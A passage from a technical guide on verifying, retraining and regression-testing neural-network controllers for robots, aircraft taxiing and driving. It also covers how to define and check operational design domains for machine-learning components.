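| Three hidden layers | Coarse | 54.4% | 5.6% |
| Two hidden layers | Fine | 30.9% | 7.4% |

The bounded unsafe volume is an upper limit on the volume of starting states from which the robot might leave the safe set. Finer cells and a larger network seem to help, but the final $\lambda$ also differed between networks, so the comparison does not isolate either effect. A drop in this upper limit need not mean an equal drop in real failures, because some of the improvement may come from boxes that fit more tightly around behaviour that was already safe.

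All three networks followed the example paths less closely afterwards, which Vlantis and colleagues expected because their method prioritizes safety over progress towards the goal. The ship policies showed a similar trade-off. Engineers therefore need to measure task performance alongside safety, or they may get a controller that is safe because it does very little.

### Loops that end in a proof

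If the penalty reached zero, every state in the safe set would lead to another state in the safe set. By induction, a robot that started there would never leave. In symbols, with $\pi$ for the trained controller and the other letters as in the definition of a controlled invariant set,

$$\forall x \in S\;\;\forall d \in D:\; F(x,\pi(x),d) \in S.$$

A controlled invariant set requires only that some safe action exists in each state. This condition is stricter because the network must output a safe action every time. None of the three networks met it.

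A training loop can run until a verifier, a program that tries to prove this condition for all states, completes a proof for the current network. If the verifier finds a counterexample, a state from which the system leaves the safe set, the engineers retrain the network and run the verifier again. Clavière and colleagues used a similar loop for the simulated car and quadrotor, but theirs ended when a search found no more failures within its budget, which is evidence of safety but not a proof.

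A verifier can also give an inconclusive answer. In the corridor example, it would flag the original cell even though the robot never touches the wall. Retraining in response would try to fix a failure that does not exist and might make the controller worse. The right response is to split the cell and check again, and to retrain only after finding a state that actually fails. Even then, the loop may never end. The network may be too small to satisfy the condition, the condition may be impossible for any controller to satisfy, or each repair may cause a new failure elsewhere.

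Another approach is to restrict the network's parameters before training. Vlantis and colleagues describe a method by Sun and Shoukry that divides the state space into cells and works out which network parameters guarantee safety in each one. It then trains a separate network for each cell, keeping its parameters within the safe ranges. The guarantee is stronger, but the method only works for robots treated as points, is limited to one kind of network, and can produce jerky movement when the robot changes cells and switches networks.

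The amount of computation required limits all these methods. The robot in the corridor has only three state variables, two for position and one for heading. The ship experiment has ten, five for each vessel, and dividing each into just ten intervals gives ten billion cells. Splitting cells only where necessary roughly halved their number in the corridor, but the ship experiment would need a far larger reduction. Cameras add a further difficulty, because a proof about TaxiNet would need a mathematical description of every picture the aircraft's camera might capture from a given stretch of runway.

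A completed proof also covers only the model that the verifier used. Vlantis and colleagues assume that the robot moves exactly as the network commands and always knows its position. A real robot whose wheels slip could leave the safe set despite a valid proof, unless the model allows for that much slip as a disturbance. The proof does not cover requirements missing from the specification, such as reaching the goal. It also applies to only one set of parameters, so any retraining requires a new proof.

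### Limiting how far retraining can go wrong

Without equations for the system, engineers can still put a statistical limit on the harm that further training might do. Cloete, Vertovec and Abate (2025), in *SPoRt*, start from a policy that already performs safely and run it $N$ times. If no run fails, they can state with confidence $1-(1-\epsilon)^N$ that its failure probability is at most $\epsilon$. They then train a new policy but never let it choose any action with more than $\alpha$ times the probability that the old policy gave it. If a run has $T$ steps, the new failure probability is at most

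$$\epsilon_{\text{new}} = \epsilon\,\alpha^{T}.$$

This limit holds before anyone has run the new policy, as long as the starting conditions and environment stay the same. It therefore also covers trial and error during training, which matters if training takes place on a real machine.

The weakness of this limit is that it grows exponentially with the length of a run. Suppose the old policy completes 1,000 runs without a failure, which gives an $\epsilon$ of about 0.3% at 95% confidence. For runs of 100 steps, as in the ship experiment, an $\alpha$ of 1.01 raises the limit to about 0.8%. An $\alpha$ of 1.05 raises it to about 39%, and at 1.1 it exceeds 100% and is uninformative. The true failure rate may be far lower, because the calculation assumes the worst case at every step. Cloete and colleagues therefore recommend the limit mainly for tasks with short runs. Correcting a serious mistake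 usually means making some action much more likely than before, but over 100 steps even small increases can make the limit too high to be useful.

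## Testing the retrained controller

Limits that engineers calculate before retraining are usually too loose to rely on, so engineers have to test the new controller itself. With conventional software, they can often rerun only the tests that a change might affect. *Regression Testing Optimization for ROS-based Autonomous Systems* (2025), a literature review, points out that this shortcut assumes changes have local effects, which is not true of autonomous systems. Retraining can alter every parameter of a network, so retraining to fix failures on dark mornings may also change what the controller does at noon.

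The next table lists the tests a changed controller should pass. Running all of them takes a lot of resources, so it makes sense to start at the top, with the tests that need the least, and stop if the controller does badly.

| Test | Source of the cases | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| Old counterexamples | The stored list of failures | The controller handles those exact runs |
| Fresh cases from the failure region | New random draws from the region | The repair extends beyond the known failures |
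| New search | A different search method, with at least the old budget | Failures are hard to find, at least for that method |
| Ordinary operation | Random draws in the proportions expected in use | The overall failure rate is below some limit |
| Slices that worked before | Random draws within each set of conditions, such as each hour of the day | The repair caused no large regression there |

The retrained controller needs to be tested in closed loop, because a model's accuracy is only limited evidence about the safety of the whole system, as Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). The tests should also measure whether the controller still completes its task, because the ship policies got better at giving way but reached their goal less often.

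### Old counterexamples and their neighbours

A regression suite is a stored set of tests that engineers rerun after every change. Old counterexamples belong in it, but passing them is weak evidence if the controller trained on them.

A retrained policy can also pass a test because the situation it was meant to handle never arises. In the ship experiment, the other vessel replays fixed movements, so a retrained policy that takes a different route may never meet it. Engineers should therefore record both whether the run passed and whether the encounter happened.

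To test more than the stored runs, engineers can vary each old failure, for example by changing the weather or moving another car. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) used language models to propose such variants for 30 failures of Autoware, an open-source driving system, and ran them in a simulator. Of 180 variants, 94 triggered a failure, but the researchers could confirm the original mechanism in only 65. Engineers also need to check the cause when the symptom matches, because two collisions can have different causes. When the researchers gave a model little more than the label of one collision, the resulting scenario ended in a red-light violation.

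All these variants ran on the unrepaired software, and 86 of them triggered no failure or did not run properly. Passing those 86 would not show that a repair worked. Engineers should run each variant on the old controller first and use it to test the repair only if the old controller fails for the original reason. Variants that the old controller passes are still useful for detecting regressions.

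A controller that passes the hardest version of a situation can still fail an easier one. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found that all four AI autopilots it studied sometimes passed a critical test and then failed a less critical version of the same situation. This happened in one or two types of scenario, at rates of 1.7% to 7.3%. Fresh random draws from the whole failure region include these easier cases.

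### Learning the habits of the search

A search method may tend to find certain kinds of failure, such as crashes when another car brakes suddenly. A controller trained with that method may learn to handle sudden braking but still crash when a car cuts in. This problem shows up when the controller does well against the search method used in training but clearly worse against another.

*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) tested for this in simulated driving. It compared policies trained on dangerous traffic from different generators, including an existing method called CAT, a rule-based generator, and the paper's own method, SAGE, which gradually makes the traffic more aggressive during training. The test scenarios were new but came from CAT and the rule-based generator.

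| Trained with | Collisions in CAT scenarios | Collisions in rule-based scenarios | Route completed in CAT scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 29.8% | 38.9% | 66.0% |
| Rule-based generator | 34.8% | 29.3% | 56.9% |
| SAGE | 30.7% | 33.4% | 67.8% |
| Ordinary traffic only | 45.4% | 46.1% | 66.5% |

The policies trained with CAT and with the rule-based generator each had the fewest collisions in its own generator's scenarios. Each also did better than the policy trained on ordinary traffic in the other generator's scenarios, so some of what they learned carried over. The rule-trained policy completed less of its route than any other. In another test, it drove about a third slower than the policy trained on ordinary traffic, which may explain part of its low collision rate.

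A larger experiment did not show the same pattern. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) averaged results over six learning algorithms, with five training runs each. In CAT's scenarios, policies trained with CAT crashed 31.3% of the time, and policies trained with a heuristic generator crashed 31.1% of the time. In the heuristic generator's scenarios, the CAT policies crashed slightly less often (26.1% against 27.9%). The paper says that policies trained with one generator often do well against it and worse against others, but these averages show no such advantage. Overfitting to the search method therefore seems to depend on the set-up, so engineers need to test for it in their own system.

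Engineers can test the retrained controller by searching for failures with a method that played no part in training. The search budget should be at least as large as before, since a shorter search may find nothing only because it stopped sooner. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) suggests two further checks. It measures a retrained policy's improvement separately on the scenes used for tuning and on new scenes, then repeats both tests with a more aggressive adversary. If the improvement disappears in the new scenes or against the more aggressive adversary, the repair is too narrow, and the engineers need more varied failures for training.

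### Finding what got worse

An overall score can hide a regression, as TaxiNet's 86% did. To find regressions, engineers can run the old and new controllers under identical conditions and count how many runs changed from pass to fail and how many from fail to pass.

Suppose the old controller passes 900 of 1,000 runs and the new one passes 920 of the same 1,000 runs. The new controller may have fixed 20 runs and broken none, or fixed 60 and broken 40. In the second case, even the overall gain is uncertain. McNemar's test uses only the 100 runs whose result changed. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would occur about 6% of the time. The 40 newly broken runs also need a separate diagnosis, because they may share a cause.

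The negative flip rate is the share of all test cases that change from right to wrong, which is 4% in this example. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) reports this rate for 16 methods of repairing image classifiers. On one dataset, a repaired classifier got 12.45% of the test images wrong that it had classified correctly before, although its loss in overall accuracy stayed within the limit the researchers considered acceptable. No method achieved the best repairs while also improving accuracy and preserving the other properties they measured. These results may not carry over to controllers, but engineers can measure the negative flip rate of a retrained controller in the same way.

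Further training can make a controller lose skills it learned earlier, which is called forgetting. In *MindDrive* (2025), a driving model improved through reinforcement learning in simulation and did best after two passes of training. With more passes, its success rate fell from 55.1% to 45.1%, which the paper attributes to forgetting. Engineers can catch this by saving the controller at several points during training and testing each version on conditions the controller used to handle well. If those results get worse, they can stop training earlier or mix in more of the old data.

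They can also limit which parameters change. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) found that fine-tuning all of a driving model's parameters led to severe forgetting when conditions differed from the training data. Freezing some layers or training only a small add-on (LoRA) reduced the forgetting, but the models then did less well on the task they were trained for. Models fine-tuned on one dataset also forgot more than models fine-tuned on the same amount of data from several sources. The benchmark uses questions about driving scenes, so a closed-loop test is still needed to measure how much the forgetting affects driving.

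Checking many slices will produce some false alarms. With 40 slices and a 5% significance level, about two will look worse by chance even if nothing has changed. Engineers should rerun the flagged slices with fresh draws before they retrain again.

### How many runs are enough

Setting the chance of $n$ clean runs, $(1-p)^n$, to 5% gives a quick rule for the 95% upper bound on the failure rate $p$:

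$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For example, 3,000 clean runs support a failure rate below 0.1%, though only for the distribution that the engineers sampled.

A single failure raises the bound on the failure rate to about $4.7/n$, or 0.16% for 3,000 runs. To support a failure rate below 0.1%, the engineers would need about 4,700 runs with no more than one failure. They should fix the number of runs in advance, because the bound is invalid if they can keep adding runs until the result looks good.

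When a controller fails more often, engineers can estimate its success rate with a margin of error. If it succeeds in a share $\hat s$ of $n$ runs, the 95% margin is about

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat s\,(1-\hat s)}{n}}.$$

An 86% success rate over 4,000 runs has a 95% margin of error of 1.1 percentage points. But a condition with 5% exposure would get only about 200 of those runs, so its margin at the same success rate is 4.8 points. A drop from 86% to 82% in that condition could easily be chance.

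The engineers need about 4,000 runs in that condition to get the margin down to 1.1 points. Getting that many by sampling from ordinary operation would take about 80,000 runs in total. It is much more efficient to draw the 4,000 runs directly from the condition and then weight the results by exposure when estimating the overall rate.

### Reusing tests and relying on one seed

A test set loses its value when its results influence the controller. This happens when engineers add its failures to the training data and, less obviously, when they test many versions on it and keep the best.

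Suppose engineers train 20 versions, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%. Any one version has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure, but there is about a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will. If the engineers deploy that version and claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.1%, the claim is wrong. This can happen even if every version is tested on fresh runs. Requiring about 6,000 failure-free runs from each version would reduce the chance that any of the 20 passes to about 5%.

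Another solution is to separate the data by purpose. Some earlier work had repaired models with part of the test data, so You, Mo and colleagues used one set for repairs, another for choosing among repaired versions, and a third for the final test. For a controller, the third set can be a random sample of conditions that the engineers draw once the design is final. If the controller does clearly worse on this sample than on the set used to choose the version, they have probably fitted it to the earlier tests. If they then change the controller, they need a new final sample, which takes only computing time in simulation.

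Bensalem and colleagues similarly recommend that developers find and fix failures until the improvement levels off, and only then carry out a statistical evaluation, because finding and fixing failures does not by itself provide a guarantee.

Training results also vary with the random seed, which determines details such as a network's starting parameters and the order of its training examples. The 1.1-point margin for 4,000 test runs does not include this variation, and running more tests on the same controller would not measure it.

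In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, the crash rate of policies trained with CAT had a standard deviation of about three percentage points between seeds. With that much variation, if engineers trained one policy with each of two equally good methods, the crash rates would differ by more than five points about a quarter of the time. With five seeds per method, the average crash rates would differ that much only about 1% of the time.

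One seed is enough to decide whether a particular network is safe to use, since the engineers can test that network, but one seed is weak evidence that the retraining method works reliably. Training several networks and deploying the best one is reasonable if the final test uses fresh runs.

### From the simulator to the real world

All these bounds describe the simulated system. If the controller does worse in real trials than in simulations of the same conditions, the simulation doesn't match reality. To find the cause, engineers can recreate a real run in the simulator using the same commands, then compare the simulated path and sensor readings with the recorded ones. Where they differ, engineers need to correct the simulator and repeat the affected tests. They should also try the retrained controller in some real conditions from the repaired region, with a person ready to take over.

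Recorded traffic can make simulated tests more realistic. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* tested policies on rare, dangerous scenes from real driving logs. Policies trained with the paper's method had near misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 90% for policies trained on ordinary traffic.

These results still depended on how the simulator moved the other cars. In the figures above, the other cars reacted to the policy. When those cars repeated their recorded movements instead, near misses became less common for all four training methods. For policies trained with CAT, the rate fell from 83% to 75% with no change to the controllers. Testing under both assumptions gives engineers some idea of how much their results depend on the simulator, though both assumptions could be wrong about real traffic.

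### Combining tests with proofs

Compositional verification splits a system into components and collects evidence about each one. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines this evidence into a lower bound on the probability that the whole system meets its specification.

Each component has a contract stating what it guarantees and under what assumptions. For example, a radar's contract might guarantee a distance reading accurate to 0.1 m if the car ahead is at least 1.8 m wide. Engineers can support a contract with simulated tests or a computer-checked proof, or they can assume it holds, for instance because the manufacturer guarantees it.

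The tool then combines the contracts. If one holds with probability at least $p_1$ and another with probability at least $p_2$, both hold with probability at least

$$p_1 + p_2 - 1.$$

If the engineers have confidence $c_1$ in one bound and $c_2$ in the other, and the evidence for the two is independent, their confidence in the combined bound is $c_1c_2$. In an emergency-braking example, tests supported the claim that distance estimates were accurate in at least 95.59% of runs, and the group assumed that the brakes worked as specified in at least 99%. Each bound had 99.9% confidence, so the combined bound was 94.59% with 99.8% confidence.

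The main saving comes from conditions in which a proof makes testing unnecessary. If a proof covers a share $q$ of the conditions, and tests show a success probability of at least $p$ in the rest, the overall success probability is at least

$$q + (1-q)\,p.$$

Vin and colleagues tried this on a simulated drone that flies along a wall in wind. They assumed that the sensors and motors worked as specified when the satellite signal and the wind were within certain limits, and could then prove that the drone would meet its specification within those limits. The limits covered 53% of the sampled conditions. The next table compares eight hours of testing with and without the proof.

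| | Testing only | Testing and proof |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs, all clean | 1,752 | 1,738 |
| Cases covered by the proof | 0 | 1,980 |
| Lower bound on success, at 99.9% confidence | 99.61% | 99.81% |

The proof roughly halved the upper bound on the failure rate, from 0.39% to 0.19%, with no increase in simulation time.

In the braking example, using the sensor guarantees raised the bound from 91.55% to 94.59%. That comparison is harder to interpret because both figures come from tests of whether the distance estimate stayed accurate. A brief error in the estimate doesn't necessarily bring the car too close to the one ahead, so testing directly whether the car got too close might have given a higher bound than either.

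This approach helps with retraining because some evidence remains valid after the change. Vin and colleagues say that engineers need to retest only the components that changed. If they retrain a network that estimates distance, a proof that the car brakes whenever the estimated distance is too short still holds. Test results for unchanged components are less safe to reuse, because how often a component passes depends on the situations it encounters, and a retrained network may lead the system into different ones. Zheng and colleagues recommend versioning the contracts together with the model, its training data and its operational domain, so that engineers can see which evidence applies to which version.

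The combined guarantee holds only if the test runs are independent draws from the stated distribution, their number does not depend on the results, the separate pieces of evidence are independent, and any guarantees the engineers assume are true. The last condition needs particular attention because the drone analysis with the proof included no simulations within the rated limits, so it would not reveal a sensor that failed to meet its specification there. A modest number of real flights within those limits would help check the assumed guarantees.

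## Defining the operational design domain of a machine-learning component

Test results hold only for the conditions the engineers sampled from. The operational design domain is the written definition of those conditions. Operators need it to know where they may use a controller, and testers need it to know what to cover. The idea comes from road vehicles, where the domain describes roads, weather and traffic. A neural network inside a vehicle needs a more detailed definition, because its performance also depends on properties of its input data, such as the brightness of a camera image.

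### Roads, weather and traffic

J3016, SAE International's vocabulary for driving automation, defines the operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions in which a driving automation system or feature is "specifically designed to function". Examples include limits on geography, weather and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems* (Torens, Gupta and colleagues) describes the other definitions in use as variations on this one.

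Two later documents, PAS 1883 (2020) from the British standards body BSI and the international standard ISO 34503 (2023), list attributes to describe and sort them into three groups. Scenery covers things that stay in place, such as roads and buildings. Environmental conditions cover weather, light, and connectivity, such as a radio link. Dynamic elements cover other road users and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

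ISO 34503 also has a tabular format for definitions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) adapts it for aircraft. Each row gives an attribute, its values and their unit, and marks the values as included or excluded. An included value is allowed in every combination with the other included values. Leaving an attribute out means assuming that it does not affect the system, and engineers have to check that assumption. For TaxiNet, nobody had listed the aircraft's shadow, which did affect the system.

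### Planned conditions and actual conditions

A system may meet conditions that its designers did not plan for. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a component for use during take-off whose domain ends at Mach 0.4 (40% of the speed of sound). Heavy cargo aircraft can often exceed that speed during take-off. The designers may have meant to leave cargo aircraft out, or they may have missed a requirement and should have set the limit at Mach 0.5. Readers cannot tell which from the limit alone, so it makes sense to record the reason for each limit.

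The terms also vary between industries, so two definitions may describe different things. In the car industry, an ODD usually applies to the whole vehicle. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the conditions for a whole system its operational domain (OD) and uses ODD only for the part that contains machine learning. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) uses "operational domain" for the actual conditions at a particular time and place.

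### Why a component needs its own domain

A car's operational design domain might include light rain. Light rain can leave drops on the camera lens, cause reflections on the road or darken the picture, and two pictures taken in the same rain can look very different. Because the car's camera network receives only pixels, its domain has to specify the range of each relevant image property, such as brightness, contrast and blur, and which combinations may occur.

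The definition of an operational design domain also has to cover how often different operating conditions occur, because estimates of a network's performance on new data assume that the new data has the same distribution as the old. If a network does badly at dusk, and dusk is more common in operation than in the tests, the network will fail more often than it did in the tests, even though every image is within the permitted range.

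At the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Torens and colleagues defined a domain for a network that detects people on a landing spot from a drone. It covers altitudes of 20 to 50 m, speeds up to 10 m/s, and pitch and roll angles within 10 degrees of level. These limits match the flights on which the group recorded its training pictures. Outside the altitude range, people look smaller or larger than they did in training, and tilting the drone changes the camera's perspective.

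A machine-learning component usually contains ordinary software that prepares the model's inputs and processes its outputs, so the component and the model can have different domains. The take-off component in Kaakai and colleagues' example covers altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 ft, since some airports lie below sea level. The designers have too little take-off data from below sea level to train a model for those altitudes, so the model's domain starts at 0 ft. Below that, the component has to bypass the model and use another function.

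Kaakai and colleagues also classify the data a model may receive according to where that data falls relative to the domain. The next table shows their categories for the take-off model, whose domain is Mach 0 to 0.4 and 0 to 15,000 ft.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the domain, with correct values | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft |
| Edge case | One parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
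| Feasible corner case | Several parameters at their limits | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | A corner that cannot occur in use | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways |
| Outlier | Outside the domain | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft |
| Inlier | Moved inside the domain by a data error | 20,000 ft recorded as 2,000 ft |
| Novelty | Inside the listed limits, but unusual in a way that nobody listed | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in much warmer air than in training |

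Range checks catch outliers but not inliers or novelties. A second, independent altimeter could expose the inlier in the table. Novelties are harder to detect, because an engineer who knew how to detect one would already have added the missing parameter to the definition. Kaakai and colleagues therefore put most of the effort into finding the right parameters during development. If a novelty leads to an impossible output, an output check may still catch the error.

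### Aviation guidance and its current status

EASA's main guidance is the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in 2024. EASA asks applicants to define an operational domain for the system and an ODD for each "AI/ML constituent", its term for a component with at least one trained model and the processing around it. Applicants also have to trace the component's parameters to any matching system parameters and show that their test data covers the component's whole domain. They can largely choose their own methods. EASA will initially accept supervised learning only in components at the three lowest of the five assurance levels for airborne equipment.

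EASA has also begun to turn its approach into formal rules. The Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates the first proposal to 10 November 2025. EASA says the proposal responds to the EU's AI Act and gives detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to the trade outlet Unmanned Airspace, the public had three months to comment, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

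SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, are writing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation from August, gave an earlier target of June 2026. By then, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first SAE ballot. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited further comments until mid-September.

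The draft that the committee presented in 2025 covers only supervised learning, in models that stay fixed once in use. Like EASA's guidance, it excludes the two highest assurance levels. A network like TaxiNet could fall within its scope if a failure would not be too severe. A controller trained by reinforcement learning, like the one in the ship experiment, could be covered only by a later issue.

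### Writing the definition

Werner and colleagues start with a list of attributes drawn from the concept of operations, a document that describes the users, their tasks and typical scenarios. They then check the list against existing standards and ask experts what is missing. To define the component's domain, they ask whether each of the system's attributes limits a physical quantity or mainly affects how the data is distributed. The behaviour of other aircraft, for example, may have no simple range but still determines which pictures the camera takes. They also add a fourth group of attributes for influences from the rest of the system, such as the settings of another component.

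The next step is to specify the ranges and the forbidden combinations of values. A table of ranges includes every combination by default, so each forbidden combination needs its own entry. An aircraft may be able to fly at a certain speed and at a certain altitude but not at both together, which is why the flight envelope in Kaakai and colleagues' example is an irregular hexagon rather than a rectangle.

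Each attribute also needs a sensor or calculation to supply its value in operation. Torens and colleagues note that it is easy to write "cobblestone" in a definition but may be hard to find a sensor that distinguishes cobblestone from concrete. Sometimes a rule can define a descriptive term by measurements, such as light rain by drop size and rainfall rate. If neither a sensor nor a rule is available, engineers need a broader limit that they can check. Some attributes matter only during data collection. For example, a network may need training images from every kind of weather even if nothing on board measures the weather.

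Werner and colleagues add two columns to the table for a component, one for the data's source and one for its distribution. A reference to the test results and the version of the network would be useful too, because retraining can change where the network works. Exclusions also belong in the record, with the failures that led to them, because a later team may otherwise remove a limit without knowing why it was there.

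The DLR group keeps this information in a software model instead of a document. An engineer defines the system's domain by entering every attribute with its full range, then selects narrower ranges for the component. The tool exports these narrower ranges as a file, and a program converts each limit into a rule for a runtime monitor. Engineers can also generate test scenarios from the same model, so the tests and the monitor are less likely to use different limits. The group tried this on recorded drone flights and simulated flights, but still had to match the names in the model to those in the flight logs.

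### A sample definition for a taxiing camera

The following definition is invented, but it uses TaxiNet's task and many of its test conditions.

| Group | Attribute | Included values | Source in operation | Training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Runway | One named runway with a painted centreline | Airport map | All from this runway |
| Scenery | Distance along the runway | 0–2,000 m | Satellite positioning | Evenly spread |
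| Environment | Height of the sun | 10–60° | Date, time and position | Evenly spread |
| Environment | Cloud | Clear, broken or overcast | Airport weather report | 20%, 40% and 40% |
| Environment | Rain | None or light | Airport weather report | 60% and 40% |
| Moving objects | Aircraft, vehicles or people ahead | None within 200 m | Air traffic control | None |
| Aircraft | Distance from the centreline | Up to 8 m on either side | Satellite positioning | Both sides |
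| Aircraft | Heading relative to the runway | Up to 30° on either side | Inertial sensors | Both sides |
| Image | Average brightness (0–255) | 60–200 | Calculated from each picture | 40–220 |
| Equipment | Camera | No reported fault | Self-test | Working camera only |

A second table records the exclusions.

| Excluded condition | Reason | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300–1,550 m along the runway | Another runway crosses here and the markings are obscured | Failures at 1,350–1,500 m, plus a margin of 50 m on each side |
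| More than 4 m off the line and pointing more than 10° away from it | The aircraft may not get back to the line within 10 seconds | Simulated runs with the true position |

An aircraft with satellite positioning still needs a camera, because a position accurate to two or three metres is enough for a rough check of the 8 m limit but far too coarse to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline.

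The training pictures deliberately cover a wider range of brightness than the definition permits, to train the network somewhat beyond the limits in case a measurement is slightly off. The row for moving objects is a weak point. The training pictures contain no moving objects, so the definition depends on air traffic control keeping the runway clear.

### Checking that the data covers the domain

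One way to measure coverage is to divide each range into intervals and count the combinations, called cells, that contain data. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, define it as

$$r_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\text{required cells that contain at least one data point}}{\text{required cells}}$$

and count coverage as sufficient only when it equals 1.

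In the taxiing example, engineers could divide the 1,750 m of permitted runway into 35 intervals of 50 m. Intervals of 10 degrees give 5 heights of the sun and 6 headings, and intervals of 2 m give 8 distances from the line. With three kinds of cloud and two of rain, the number of cells is

$$35 \times 5 \times 6 \times 8 \times 3 \times 2 = 50{,}400.$$

The second exclusion removes 8 of the 48 combinations of distance from the line and heading. If the engineers also rule out rain from a clear sky, they remove one of the six combinations of cloud and rain, which leaves 35 × 5 × 40 × 5 = 35,000 required cells. The calculation omits brightness, which depends largely on the sun and the clouds and can be checked separately.

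Random sampling fills these cells slowly. With 40,000 pictures spread at random over the 35,000 cells, about 32% of the cells would still be empty. It would take about 366,000 random pictures to bring the expected number of empty cells down to one. Listing the cells left empty by the first 40,000 pictures and generating one picture for each would take only about 11,200 more. Stefani and colleagues use this approach in their method, where each check produces a list of missing combinations, the engineers run those scenarios, and then they check again.

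Reducing the number of required cells becomes more important as attributes are added. Stefani and colleagues tried their method on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. Four of its five variables give over six million cells, but they had 1.97 million rows of data from earlier work. Before counting cells, they look for attributes to merge, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, and for combinations that are impossible or harmless for physical reasons.

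For example, if each aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 ft per minute, their height difference can change by at most 320 ft in three seconds. Two aircraft 1,000 ft apart in height three seconds before they pass are therefore in no danger of colliding, and the engineers can drop that cell. The group reports that the method shrinks the space to be checked by roughly 60%. The engineers remove a cell only if they can show that it is impossible or not critical, though they could also drop very unlikely cells with the certification authority's agreement.

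Full coverage is a weak result on its own. If the network fails in 30% of the runs in some cell, a single test run there still has a 70% chance of passing. Wide intervals can also hide failures. With intervals of 500 m along the runway, one picture taken at 1,100 m would count as covering everything from 1,000 to 1,500 m, so TaxiNet's trouble at the crossing could go unnoticed. Stefani and colleagues therefore use narrower intervals for more critical parameters. Engineers must know in advance which parameters those are, and a falsification search can help them find out.

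### The objection that nobody can specify such a domain

Engineers often use machine learning when they cannot fully specify the conditions in which a system has to work, because a network can learn from examples instead. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that this makes it difficult to specify a precise operational design domain afterwards.

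Their own experiment, on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing, shows some of the difficulty. The network's domain requires clear daylight, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and a position inside an approach cone. The cone extends from 0.08 to 3 nautical miles before the runway and up to 4 degrees to either side, and it also limits the aircraft's angle of descent, pitch, roll and yaw. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 pictures in an existing training set, or about 64%, were taken from inside the cone, so the group removed the rest. They could not check the weather and lighting in the same way because the data set did not record them.

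In their 2024 position paper *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid argue that the problem is more fundamental than missing records. People describe a domain in terms that matter to them, such as fog and rain, but a network processes arrays of numbers and may have trouble with entirely different things. In their example, a widely used network detected a bus in a picture of street art on a building, a mistake that a more detailed human description would not have helped anyone predict. They warn that relying on such descriptions can create false confidence, and that adding more rows or more training data may not be worthwhile.

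TaxiNet partly supports this argument. The aircraft's shadow probably would not have confused a person steering it. But people would expect dim mornings and obscured markings to cause problems, and the search found both using ordinary, human-readable conditions.

Ryan and McDermid propose examining the network to find out where it works, then using the result to improve the description and decide on safety measures. They would retrain the network only if a gap is serious and there is no better way to deal with it. They say they are unsure how feasible this is. Falsification can partly show where the network works, but only within the conditions that people choose to vary.

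An incomplete definition can still be useful. Weyns and Andersson (2023), in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain*, acknowledge that it is often impossible to define a domain completely, especially for systems that learn, but add that every system has a domain because of how its designers built it, whether or not anyone has written it down. Leaving out the definition would make a network's limits harder to check without making the network work in more places.

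### Setting limits from data, risk or performance

If engineers cannot derive the limits from a full specification, they can base them on the training data, as Torens and colleagues did for the drone. This is quick, and it keeps the network away from conditions outside the range of that data. But the range does not show whether there are gaps inside it. A training set with flights only at 20 m and 50 m would produce the same altitude limits as one with flights at every height between them. The network may also perform badly in conditions that were common in training, or well in conditions that were not.

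Another approach, which Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance apply to a self-parking car, starts with a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian. They trace the events that lead to a collision and list the conditions that affect each event. Rain, fog, lighting and the angle of the sun affect detection, for example, while a wet or snowy surface affects braking. This links every attribute to safety, but the analysis includes only causes that somebody thinks of, so it would probably have missed TaxiNet's shadow.

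The hazard analysis does not give exact limits, so the two researchers refine them by fitting decision trees to simulated runs. Some of the published rules look doubtful. A car travelling at 60 km/h in moderate rain can match one rule that places it inside the domain and another that places it outside. If "fog" is measured in metres of visibility, as in the accompanying list of units, the rules also permit driving at that speed in very heavy rain when visibility is below about 2.6 km but forbid it when visibility is better. The contradiction may come from a condition lost in printing, and the visibility rule may come from having few runs in those conditions. Engineers should check that learned limits make physical sense and then test them on new runs.

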